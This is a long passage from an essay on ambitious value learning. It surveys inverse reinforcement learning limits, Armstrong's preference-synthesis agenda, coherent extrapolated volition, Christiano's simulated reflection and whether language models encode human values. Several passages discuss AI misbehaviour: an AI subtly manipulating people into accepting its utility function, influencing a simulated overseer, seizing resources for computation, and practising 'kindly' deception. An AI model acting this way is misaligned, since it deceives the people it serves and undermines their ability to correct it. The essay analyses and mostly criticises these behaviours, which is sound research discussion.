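The method requires everyone to share the same true reward function, which is reasonable for several operators teaching a robot the same task but not for two people ordering lunch. The remaining set may also include useless reward functions. In the example, equal rewards for cake and salad are still allowed and would give an AI no reason to choose either, so Kim and colleagues add further rules for picking a function from the set. Someone must also set the limits, and to say that Ana loses at most 0.2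 points by always eating cake, they must already know roughly how much she would have liked the salad.

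## Can brains, speech and psychology supply what behaviour leaves out?

People judge how much a friend would have liked the salad by what she says and whether she regrets the cake, as well as by what she orders. They also assume that her mind works much like their own. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour and simplicity can't determine a person's values, wants machines to use similar evidence. His *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three sources: reading the models in a person's head directly, noticing when events surprise her or make her regretful, and treating some of her statements as true reports of what she thinks.

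Of brains, speech and psychology, only brains would supply new data. Christiano's lookup table already includes everything Ana would say and every facial expression she would make, so a learner with the table can predict when she would express regret. But it has no reason to treat the regret as better evidence of her values than the choice she regrets.

### Opening up the planner

The rational cake-lover and the indifferent automaton order the same lunch every day, but the cake-lover compares the dishes while the automaton follows a list of instructions. If a brain scan could show how each one reasons, we could tell them apart.

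*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* imagines this kind of access to Alice, the poker player who may want either to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. She estimates her chance of winning by mixing two numbers, *h*₁ from her cards and *h*₂ from Bob's behaviour:

$$P = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_2$$

Suppose her cards are strong, so *h*₁ is 0.95, but Bob looks confident, so *h*₂ is 0.1. If *a* = 1 and she calls whenever *P* is above 0.5, she calls because she expects to win. If *a* = 0 and she calls whenever *P* is *below* 0.5, she also calls, but because she expects to lose. Anyone who could read her program could tell these two cases apart.

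That conclusion assumes that *P* is her estimate of the chance of winning. If she thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff, 0.1 might be her estimate of the chance of *losing*, and the second program would be trying to win. How a number connects to the rest of the program can help show what it means. If Alice corrects *h*₂ whenever Bob shows his cards, and the corrections make it better at predicting who wins, *h*₂ is hard to interpret as anything but a prediction.

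Even when part of a person's mind works badly, its connections to other parts may reveal its purpose. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to hint at "dolphin", and Alice guesses "New York". Her model of Bob's word associations gets worse with every round, so by itself it looks as if its purpose is to make her lose. But if it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she thinks about Bob, the natural interpretation is that she is trying to understand him and failing.

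Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* describes the general problem using three kinds of access to a system. With *black-box* access, an observer can see what the system does in any situation. *White-box* access also reveals the algorithm, but not what its parts mean, as if random strings had replaced all the names in a program. *Structured white-box* access adds labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

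Somebody has to supply these labels, and a preference for simplicity is no more help here than it was with behaviour. If one part of an algorithm holds beliefs, another holds preferences, and both feed into an action selector, swapping the first two labels doesn't change the arrows in the diagram. An observer could also shrink "beliefs" and "preferences" to wires that only pass information along, and count everything else as the action selector. This gives the indifferent automaton again, and it is simpler than the sensible labelling because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

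One reader objected that dividing a program into parts adds little to its length, and that programs built from reusable parts are usually shorter. For example, a hockey match is easier to describe if you separate what the teams want from how they play, because they swap ends after the first period. The reply was that the division that makes a program shortest need not be the one that separates values from everything else, though this was worth testing. Another reader suggested that preferences may exist only in onlookers' interpretation, in which case no part of the algorithm would correspond to them. Armstrong's position allows for this, since he treats preferences as a way of interpreting an agent. But if the reader is right, even a perfect brain scan might not contain anything to label as a preference.

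Armstrong proposes adding assumptions until only a sensible labelling fits, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises. An algorithm could soon sort a brain into plausible parts if a few such assumptions are enough, but even a great many examples might not separate values, beliefs and biases if they are too tangled together. Existing brain scanners can show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts, but finding the activity that represents cake would not reveal whether Ana's craving for it is a value or a temptation.

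### Regret and lies

*Normative assumptions* examines the idea that regret reveals what people value. Chance decides whether a man receives a sword or a phone. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. Let *d* be how much more he values the sword than the phone. Let *h*ₛ be how much he values saying "I'm happy" rather than "I'm unhappy" after getting the sword, and *h*ₚ the same after getting the phone. In slightly simplified notation, his words imply

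$$\text{rational: } h_s \ge 0 \ge h_p \qquad \text{anti-rational: } h_s \le 0 \le h_p$$

We can't learn anything about *d* from either case, because he had no influence over the gift. If we assume expressions of regret are truthful, *d* must be positive, so he prefers the sword. But he could still be anti-rational, since he might love the sword, want to lie about it, and fail.

It helps if he can also do something to get the sword. If he tries to get it, and we already assume that he values it, he must be rational about gifts. He could still be anti-rational about speech, but someone who is rational in one area and anti-rational in the other takes longer to describe than someone who is rational in both. The preference for simple explanations, which was useless on its own, now favours the explanation that he is rational in both.

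The assumption is often false. Someone unwrapping a phone in front of a beloved aunt will probably say he is delighted, whether or not he is. If the learner needs a long list of the circumstances in which regret is genuine, the sensible account is no longer simple. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret they consider genuine, but this also assumes that their answers are right. A reader pointed out that we learn nothing from the regret of someone who regrets every choice. An AI that relied on regret alone might also try to stop people from feeling it.

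Lies may also offer clues to people's values. People who claim values they don't have often hesitate or grimace, as they do when they lie about facts. Because researchers can check statements about facts but not about values, *Using lying to detect human values* proposes training an AI to spot lies about facts and then running it on statements about values. Armstrong suggests this might work because people carry a model of their own values and use much the same model to understand others, so values feel like facts to them.

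A lie detector would not catch people who are sincerely wrong about themselves. One reader had mostly seen people who truly believed they were kind or loved animals, and who failed to notice when they behaved otherwise. Lie detection might remove deliberate lies from the data, but the learner would still face the harder conflicts, in which people mean what they say and do something else.

### When words and choices conflict

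Ana sincerely says she is on a diet, but eats cake whenever she sees it. *Acknowledging human preference types to support value* analyses such conflicts by separating *liking* (the pleasure she gets), *wanting* (what drives her to act) and *approving* (what she thinks she should do). It proposes estimating liking from facial expressions, wanting from behaviour using IRL, and approving by asking people to score each outcome. The table gives made-up scores for Ana.

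| Outcome | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees cake and eats it | 10 | 10 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| Sees cake and resists | 0 | −8 | 6 | −2 | −8 |
| Never sees cake | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

An AI that maximises wanting, or the sum, will serve Ana cake. One that maximises approval has no reason to spare her the temptation, because she approves equally of resisting cake and never seeing it. One that maximises the lowest score will keep the cake out of sight. The essay's three formulas split in a similar way for a dieter called Bob. Two rank eating the sugar highest, and the third, which starts from the lowest score, ranks never seeing it highest.

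The scales matter as much as the rule. If the observer had measured liking and wanting in units five times as large, those scores would be a fifth of their present size. The sums would then be −2, 4.4 and 6, and the rule that favoured serving the cake would favour hiding it. The essay calls for putting the scores on a common scale, but facial expressions, choices and questionnaires don't share one. The essay suggests asking people how they want their conflicts settled.

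One reader would avoid adding up the scores. Instead, the AI would record what each preference is about, such as health or sweetness, and have rules for which concern takes priority in which situation. A rule that long-term aims take priority over immediate comfort could also apply to exercise or learning a language. Unlike the scores, such a rule would not have to be adjusted for every situation, though someone would still have to choose it. Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, was optimistic about resolving conflicts between speech and action, but noted that the essay's rules had not been tried on real problems.

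In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tested methods for estimating people's values from their choices and stated reasons. They used real data from 2020, when a Dutch municipality asked 1,376 people to divide 100 points among six energy policies. Of these people, 876 explained at least one choice in writing. Human annotators identified the values in the explanations, and the study used the five most common. Liscio and colleagues took the philosophical view that if people's values guide a choice, those values will appear in the reasons they give for it, so their methods favoured the reasons when the points and reasons conflicted.

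Suppose a resident gives 60 points to energy storage, because of nature, and 40 to leaving things to the market, because of cost. Judging by what residents wrote overall, cost is relevant to both policies and nature only to storage. The five methods then treat her as follows:

- Points alone give cost a score of 100 and nature 60, so cost comes first.
- Reasons alone produce a tie, with one mention each.
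- Using reasons only to break ties in the points changes nothing, because cost is already ahead.
- Looking for contradictions between her two explanations changes nothing either, because nature is not relevant to the market policy.
- Giving reasons priority over points removes cost from the storage policy, since she didn't mention it there. Cost falls to 40, and nature comes first with 60.

Liscio and colleagues compared the methods' rankings with those of human evaluators and found that dealing with the conflicts improved the estimates. They also tested a strategy of first questioning the participants whose words and points disagreed most, which did about as well as standard strategies. The test used the existing annotations as the participants' answers, so the participants had no chance to reconsider.

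This is useful evidence that people's words can correct what is inferred from their choices. But the test measured agreement with human readers, as it did for Evans and colleagues' walkers, so it can't show that the readers were right. The resident may have left out cost because it was too obvious to mention, or named nature because it sounded better. And a ranking of five values for a local energy policy covers far less than a utility function for every possible history.

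### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda tries to turn evidence from people's minds and words into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in which the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining preferences. According to *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, the AI needs a human theory of mind, which its designers will have to build in deliberately. Armstrong put the chance that this route could lead to a safe AI at a little over 10%.

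The agenda starts with *partial preferences*, comparisons that people make in their heads while holding the rest of the world fixed. *Partial preferences and models* gives the example of someone deciding whether to run or walk, who might be thinking about her health and how she will look to passers-by, or only about the monster behind her. In each case, she prefers one option as far as those considerations go. Armstrong defines these comparisons as her preferences. That is a normative assumption, but it avoids the impossibility result because the comparisons are in her head, not in her behaviour.

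At any moment, people have only a few comparisons in mind, so the learner works out how they would answer short hypothetical questions, avoiding long stories that might sway them. It weights each comparison by how strongly the person feels about it, giving less weight to extreme or unfamiliar situations. It then groups similar comparisons, extends each group to cover all possible worlds, and adds the results.

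This process can't always preserve every comparison. In *Toy model piece #1*, someone thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. The coast is a loop, so no set of scores can rise all the way round, and the utility function has to contradict at least one of the comparisons.

The next step is to adjust these weights using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. Suppose Ana's wish for the taste of cake has a weight of 3 and her wish for a healthy lunch has a weight of 2, so cake wins by 1. If she also has a meta-preference for not being ruled by cravings, with a weight of 2, it reduces the weight of taste from 3 to 1, and salad wins by 1. If the meta-preference had a weight of only 0.5, cake would still win. *Toy model #6* notes that the agenda treats rationality in the same way, as one method people may favour for resolving conflicts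 among their own preferences. Whether Ana's craving counts as a mistake therefore depends on what she thinks of it and how strongly.

People can also have preferences about the method itself, such as wanting moral principles to count for more than passing wishes. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, by the researcher Charlie Steiner, summarises the procedure as working from the top level down and updating the method after each level. Finally, the designers check that the result is not a disaster. Armstrong aims for an adequate function rather than an elegant one, and hopes that different reasonable choices will all lead to an acceptable one.

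*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the agenda by hand for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot thinks it is bad for any object to move further along a conveyor belt, because the object will eventually leave the room. But it has no opinion on whether a blue egg is better off on the belt or on the floor. The procedure fills this gap by giving the two categories the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get positive scores, which Armstrong admits makes no sense. The scores disappear only because he has given the robot a meta-preference that nothing except the bins should matter. A person might not have a meta-preference that corrects every odd result.

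The toy model is also limited because Armstrong invented the robot's preferences and their weights, and assumed that machine learning would correctly group similar answers and ignore unimportant differences. He also tried the procedure informally on his own taste in films and concluded that it had no single clear outcome. He took this as support for his view that a utility function is constructed rather than discovered. The final check for disasters is then more important, because two careful constructions could produce different functions.

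Extending partial preferences to all possible worlds may be the hardest step. One reader valued positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, and doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. He assigned the problem to an earlier stage, in which the learner works out what the person's concepts refer to, but the plan still needs a solution.

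People may also reject the finished function just because a machine is telling them what they want. Armstrong suggested involving them in its construction. He also considered letting the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting the function, if everyone was confident that it was safe. A reader asked why people shouldn't just be allowed to change it. That seems better, because a person's objections are evidence about her values, and an AI that talks her out of them destroys that evidence.

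### Psychology and how people want to be modelled

Armstrong's agenda still aims for a utility function. A reader of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* argued that this is the wrong place to start and cited papers by Sotala and by Sarma, Safron and Hay as examples of a psychological approach. That approach would first establish what human values are and how the brain represents them, and only then derive a utility function.

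The "Less Is More" test shows why evidence beyond behaviour might matter. A child is shown a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and knows that she will get the one she doesn't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats and get two. A learner that assumed they were choosing what they wanted would infer that they prefer fewer treats. Psychologists can explain the failure as poor self-control, and neuroscientists have found that wanting and liking involve distinct processes in the brain.

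The same reader compared values to law, which people revise when their picture of the world changes. When email appeared, legislators and judges had to decide what the privacy of letters was meant to protect. A utility function can describe someone's choices before and after such a change, but not the reasoning that led from one to the other. Psychologists could study that reasoning, which might help with the neighbour who stops believing in her ancestors' spirits. But their findings alone can't establish which revisions are improvements. An accurate theory of how people come to care less about strangers would not show that an AI should encourage this.

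Steiner thinks people's own views should help decide how an AI interprets them. In comments on Armstrong's agenda, he compares his opinion to the "bitter lesson", Sutton's name for the finding that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. In *New year, new research agenda post*, he proposes a procedure that relies less on categories chosen in advance. With unlimited computing power, an AI would generate a huge variety of predictive models of the world, each including a claim about what a person values. One model might include "Charlie is dancing" as a basic fact and use the claim that he likes dancing to predict his day. The AI would score the models using labelled examples and starting rules, such as favouring simple models that predict well, then combine the best ones to evaluate plans.

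The AI would also look for people's preferences about how they are modelled. Suppose the best prediction of a smoker's behaviour comes from a model in which he wants cigarettes, but he wants anyone modelling him to treat this as an addiction. The AI would adjust its rules slightly toward that preference and run the process again. Steiner expects the same kind of preference to be needed for recognising manipulation. If an AI's model of people leaves out the possibility of manipulating them, then whenever they rate a deception highly, it will conclude that they love being deceived.

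Steiner says this is only a sketch. He lists the missing pieces, including how to translate between a person's concepts and the AI's, which biases to identify at the start, and what to do about an AI that can alter its own hardware. He had run no experiments and was still working out which theorems to try to prove. He argues that the work is worth doing early because a known method of value learning would let safe systems learn about people from ordinary data, without waiting for expensive human feedback.

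He also worries about the choice of starting rules, which may be the hardest part to get right. A smoker might call cigarettes an addiction every morning and one of life's pleasures every evening. If the starting rules give more weight to what he says in the morning, the AI will infer that he wants it to discount his craving, and it will discount the craving further in each round. Rules that favour the evening could lead just as steadily to the opposite result. Steiner's procedure lets people correct how an AI models them, but the AI already needs a model of them to recognise a correction.

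## Could people's idealised reflection define the function?

Steiner's procedure starts from people as they are and uses their views about themselves to correct the result. Other proposals define the utility function as whatever people would arrive at if they thought for long enough in good conditions, and leave the AI to predict it. In this strategy, which Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, the designers specify a way to find the goal instead of the goal itself.

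This makes value learning mostly a prediction problem. Christiano's lookup table already includes what Ana would write if somebody gave her a quiet house, a good library and two hundred years, and then asked for her utility function. The AI no longer has to infer her values from her lunch orders, but its designers have to assume that what she would write is right, or at least better than anything else in the table. Three proposals make different versions of this assumption.

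### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Suppose we looked inside Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That hope would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. In a milder example from Alignment Forum's *normative extrapolated volition*, someone wants to outlaw green shoes and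 believes they are acting out of kindness. A printout of their emotions would show bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change their mind.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does this for everyone at once. The AI starts with models of people's minds, perhaps complete readouts of their brains, and predicts what they would want under four changes:

- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
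- They think faster, which in this proposal also covers thinking better.
- They are more like the people they wish they were, so Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred counts against the hatred.
- They have "grown up farther together", arguing and living with other people instead of deciding everything alone.

People's wishes also determine which of their desires the AI should include. The AI then looks for agreement, but a majority is not enough, because a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if each person with the weak preference counted for 1 and each person with the strong one counted for 7, the minority would win by 70 to 60 in every hundred people.

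The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) describes the shared desires as the source of the AI's utility function. The original proposal is looser and treats CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a first process that finds out what humanity would want to run and might then replace itself with a constitution, a different kind of AI or nothing at all. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, the AI must leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

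Yudkowsky describes the essay as already obsolete because he had changed his mind about part of CEV, though readers sometimes think he gave up on it at once. He had mixed up a process for asking what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and he now thought that most of his rules about agreement belonged to the description. If the process needed a compromise at every step, it would be hard to get rid of a bad starting rule. However, he added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

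### Centuries of thought in a simulation

CEV leaves its central step, the extrapolation, as "something complicated". Christiano (2012) tried to be exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay critical of the idea, the designers build a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment in which that model spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function *U* is whatever function the simulated person comes up with. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* defines *U(w)* similarly, as how good he would judge the world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

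Such a definition can be precise even if nobody can calculate the answer. The number of primes smaller than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is definite, for example, although nobody will ever count them. Like us, the AI can reason about what the person would probably write without running the simulation, and it can improve its estimate as it becomes more capable. Even with a crude estimate, it would conclude that she is unlikely to want everyone dead.

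Two dangers are specific to this design. The AI might turn everything within its reach into computers to estimate *U* very accurately. It would also score well if the simulated person wrote down a function easy to satisfy, so it has an incentive to influence her. The designers can reduce the second danger by giving her no contact with the AI, though she may eventually want to reason about what it will do with her answer.

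Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously specified a precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and the consequences would not be obviously terrible. Goals discussed in the earlier literature, such as maximising smiles or calculating π, do not meet even this low standard.

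### Learning from the lives people would choose

Wei Dai, who worried that different experiences would give Ana different values, proposed learning in two stages. In the first, the AI learns from present-day Ana only a partial utility function, covering how she wants to live while she works out what she values. She might want safety, other people to talk to and help with philosophical problems, with no powerful system pushing her towards a conclusion. The AI uses this to calculate a probability distribution over the future lives she would prefer. In the second stage, it learns the full function only from those lives. If Ana objects today to being influenced by advertisers, and this happens in 300 of 1,000 simulated futures, the AI would learn from the other 700.

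Even after filtering the lives, the learner still has to interpret what happens in them. If a safe, well-informed and philosophically experienced Ana still eats cake at lunch, the learner again has to decide whether she is tempted. It could ask her, which would bring the scheme closer to Christiano's. Dai also suggested an alternative without simulated lives, in which people could ask an AI that is very good at answering philosophical questions, "What is my utility function?"

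### Which behaviour each scheme trusts

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah replies that schemes like these can usually be recast as assumptions about how people make mistakes. None of the three explicitly uses a mistake model, but each treats some part of human behaviour as reliable and the rest as open to correction.

| Scheme | What goes in | What comes out | What the designers trust |
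|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Models of everyone's minds and the AI's knowledge of the world | Wishes that extrapolated people share, or a better process for finding them | People's wishes about who to become and which of their desires should count |
| Christiano's formalisation | A model of one brain and a description of its surroundings | A utility function | What that person writes at the end |
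| Dai's two stages | One person's wishes about how to live while reflecting, then their behaviour in such lives | A utility function | Those wishes, and the behaviour in the lives they select |

In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah gives the example of people who say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation. They may be wrong, and might have been better off letting the AI make arguments to them about what they care about. If the learner accepts what Ana says she wants, it will rule out every life in which she hears those arguments, perhaps including the ones in which she understands herself best.

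Dai accepted this in his own case. He wants to be free from manipulation only because he doesn't know how to safely let an AI argue with him about his values. If he knew, he might let it, to avoid the trouble and risk of working them out alone. Shah thought the scheme might still find a function close enough for a great future, and that its mistake model was better than most. That seems fair, because it is easier to believe that Ana knows roughly which conditions help her think than that she is close to optimal in everything she does. But a mistake about those conditions affects every later conclusion, because they determine whom the AI listens to.

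A reader asked Shah whether an AI could understand that the values it learns now are only "interim" ones, which people hold while they work out what they really want. Shah thought it might be enough for the AI to be uncertain about the utility function and to expect systematic mistakes, but agreed that the problem looked hard. The reader also considered a more modest goal, an AI that leaves people's moral thinking alone. But in a world with many AIs serving different owners, Ana's AI would also have to protect her from the others, and it could not do this by blocking every argument that reached her. It would need to tell manipulation from honest discussion, and an AI that can do that is already close to being able to help her reason.

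### The order of the arguments

Even if a long reflection gives Ana time to hear both arguments, her life goals could still depend on which she hears first, because the first argument can change how she judges the second.

Suppose Ana gives animal welfare a weight of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument A would raise the weight by 0.3, but it convinces only people whose weight is at least 0.4. Argument B would lower it by 0.3, but it convinces only people whose weight is at most 0.6. If she hears A first, she moves to 0.8 and B no longer persuades her. If she hears B first, she moves to 0.2 and A no longer persuades her. Nobody lies to her in either case and she hears the same arguments, but their order determines her final weight, and more time with them would not remove the difference.

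A participant in the discussion with Shah argued that good reasoners should not end up in this position. Someone who updates correctly multiplies their odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence, so the order makes no difference. Even odds become 2 to 1 whether they are multiplied by 4 and then by ½, or in reverse. The reply was that this applies to beliefs. Unless there is some fact about how much animals matter, the weight Ana gives them is not a belief, and correct reasoning does not determine it. The participant then suggested that if experience changes values in ways we can understand, an AI could at least learn the *distribution* of values that people might come to hold. That may be possible, but another reader asked what the AI would then optimise.

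Yudkowsky's CEV addresses order-dependence by measuring how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, which he calls *spread*. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. This is probably the safest response, but it means the process does not rank every possible history. Christiano's procedure always produces a full ranking, since the simulated person has to submit an answer, but that ranking may depend on something as arbitrary as which book she read first.

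The designers could combine the two ideas by defining the outcome from a thousand simulations, each with the library in a different order, and keeping only the conclusions that nearly all of them share. This would test Lukas's hope that the order of arguments rarely matters, but it would leave the outcome undefined on questions where the simulations disagreed.

### Choosing the conditions

Somebody also has to choose the conditions for reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists choices in Christiano's procedure, such as whose brain to model, at what age to start, what surroundings to simulate and how long to run the simulation. Even simplifying the brain model can be a moral decision. Hunger makes people less generous and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing what it feels like is part of why people care about those who suffer. Perhaps the simulated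 person should get hungry but make decisions only after eating. The essay concludes that the procedure replaces the question of what is right, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has reliable intuitions.

No set of conditions for reflection is clearly the correct one. Giving Ana all the relevant facts seems neutral and corrects errors like Fred's, but she may know every fact about a case and still be torn between loyalty to a friend and fairness to strangers. A mind that could hold all the facts in the universe would also be so unlike hers that its preferences might mean nothing to her.

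The designers could ask Ana which conditions she trusts, but she may be undecided about this too, or choose badly, for example by picking a retreat with a charismatic teacher. They could ask instead which conditions she would choose after proper reflection, but then they need to know what proper reflection is. Checking whether Ana approves of the process after reflecting doesn't help, because after fifty years in a sect she would say that the sect had been the ideal place to think.

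Yudkowsky recognised in 2004 that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each acceptable by its own standards, or might all lead to much the same place. He suggested that CEV might compare the possible starting points and endpoints to see whether one was obviously best. If none was, the designers' first choice would determine the outcome.

A defender can reply that the result doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Some people are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs separate bald from not bald. In the same way, almost any version of Ana that had thought carefully would want to cure painful diseases and would not want to fill the galaxy with paperclips. Where her possible selves agree, she has good reason to defer to them, even if none of them has special authority. This reply is convincing for an AI that only has to avoid disasters, but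 ambitious value learning also needs answers where those selves disagree.

A further difficulty is that if the reflection process defines Ana's values, it can't get them wrong. Yet during the process she might lose her mind after two centuries alone, or a community of simulated thinkers might bully its dissenters until everyone agreed. Anyone who calls these outcomes failures is judging the process by some other standard. The designers can add precautions against the failures they foresee, but those precautions come from people's present judgement, which the process was meant to improve on.

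CEV has a check: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This works for changes that people would come to regret, but not for changes that remove the regret, like the fifty years in the sect. Idealised reflection therefore looks more trustworthy as evidence of what people value than as the definition of what they value.

### Whether different people would agree

Even if each person's reflection had a single outcome, CEV would need different people's outcomes to overlap. *The Life-Goals Framework*, an essay that assumes there are no objective moral facts, argues that people differ in their life goals, meaning what matters to them by their own judgment. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist come to accept each other's arguments, stop trying to impose their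 moralities on each other, and turn out to share one extrapolated volition. The paper argues that this is not a useful way to think about AI, and that we should not expect people's moralities to merge.

Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying moral theory for everyone to find, and expected that people would have to settle the answer by making decisions. CEV needs only enough agreement to choose the next process, not a complete merger. In the discussion with Shah, one participant pointed to the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of *Pareto-topia*, a future that is far better by the standards of every human value system, even though those systems contradict each other. If there is that much to gain, people with different values could agree on a great deal before they had to fight over the rest. Shah accepted the point but thought it supported his doubts about the original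 plan, since a single utility function has to settle the rest.

Recent critics go further and question whether idealised wishes deserve priority at all. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the assumption that a hypothetical, idealised humanity reflects our values more truly than the messy preferences we express today. This is too strong as a general objection, because hardly anyone would insist on giving Fred the empty box. The objection has more force the further the extrapolation goes. The 2004 essay advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because we are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. The essay argues that AI needs different precautions, but an AI that extrapolates badly could do far more harm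 than a meddling friend.

Two papers from 2026 keep some of the idealisation but give up the single endpoint. *Positive Alignment* treats CEV as a forerunner of its own aim, AI that helps people flourish. It does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to anything coherent, and it plans for many actors with many different goals.

*Position* (2026) agrees that AI should aim at something better than the preferences people reveal in their behaviour, but objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem before it yields an answer. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because achieving almost any set of goals requires them. CEV already depends on accuracy and competence, since it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and we can test both today. The two proposals differ on honesty. An AI following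 CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humans would approve of some kindly deception, whereas the minimum standard would rule this out whatever anyone's idealised self might want. Beyond that minimum, the paper leaves the choice between ways of life to pluralism, so it does not rank the honest and competent futures that remain.

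## Do large language models already contain the function?

Inverse reinforcement learning, Armstrong's agenda and the reflection schemes need someone to supply assumptions about people, such as which choices are mistakes and whose regret is genuine. People write about these things in novels, advice columns, court judgments and online arguments, and large language models learn by predicting such text. If you tell a current model that Ana eats cake whenever she sees it but orders salad a day ahead, it will very probably conclude that she is tempted, not that she hates cake and keeps eating it by mistake, even though nobody programmed that assumption into it.

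Some people therefore argue that a language model's judgement of outcomes could serve as the utility function. For this to work, the model has to predict how people would judge an outcome, its judgements have to form a function fit to be maximised, and an AI has to act on that function. The evidence that models can predict human judgements is much better than the evidence for the other two conditions.

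### Barnett's argument

In a story by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Adding that she must survive doesn't fix the wish, because she could survive with terrible burns. The story shows how much people leave unstated even in a simple request.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had largely overcome this difficulty, since it usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He defined the *value identification problem* as finding an explicit function whose ratings of outcomes match ordinary people's judgments fairly accurately. Understanding people isn't enough to solve this problem, because an AI might lie about what it knows or stay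 silent, but anyone can ask GPT-4 about an outcome and read the answer. Barnett expected that programmers would soon be able to ask the same question of a model that also handled images, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he treated getting an AI to pursue the function as a separate problem. He argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, had once expected both problems to be hard, and should be more optimistic now that one looked easier. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise. Much of the discussion was about who had believed what, but one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI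 to handle language so well so early.

When Bostrom described the value-loading problem in 2014, nobody knew how to tell a computer what "happiness" meant. A language model learns the meaning from how people use the word, and further training makes it act on such concepts most of the time. In 2025 some people concluded that the value-loading problem was basically solved. A more modest claim survived criticism, which is that developers now have something that could plausibly serve as a description of human values, where they previously had nothing. On this view, the problem is still unsolved, but people can now work on it.

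### Predicting what people would judge

In familiar situations, current models are good at judging what people would want. If a child asks where to find the farm that the family's old dog has gone to live on, a model can work out that the dog has probably died and suggest asking their parents, instead of taking the request literally and looking for farms.

This doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem that behaviour and simplicity can't determine what people want. Text contains people's *explanations* of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, so a model can learn the normative assumptions that people share. But a designer who uses the model's verdicts as the utility function assumes that those explanations are right. A model trained to predict text has learned what people write about their values, which may differ from what they value. If most writing about diets describes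 every craving as a weakness, the model may classify Ana's love of cake as one, even if she would be happier giving in to it.

Participants in the debate also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people tell you when you ask them to judge an outcome. Others meant what people would want after long reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and asking a model how good something is won't necessarily reveal that. Barnett considers CEV an aspiration, not a minimum standard for avoiding disaster, and points out that the genie needed only an ordinary person's judgement to rescue the mother safely. This is a good reply for cases like the burning building, but ambitious value learning, as Shah defines it, needs more. The function must also cover questions on which ordinary people contradict themselves, such as how large a population should be, and a model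 trained on human writing has learned their conflicting answers.

### From good answers to a function

To turn a language model into a utility function, someone has to choose the question it answers and decide how to describe each possible history of the world. Both choices affect the result. Like Ana with her pictures of possible worlds, the model would overlook a genocide that the description left out.

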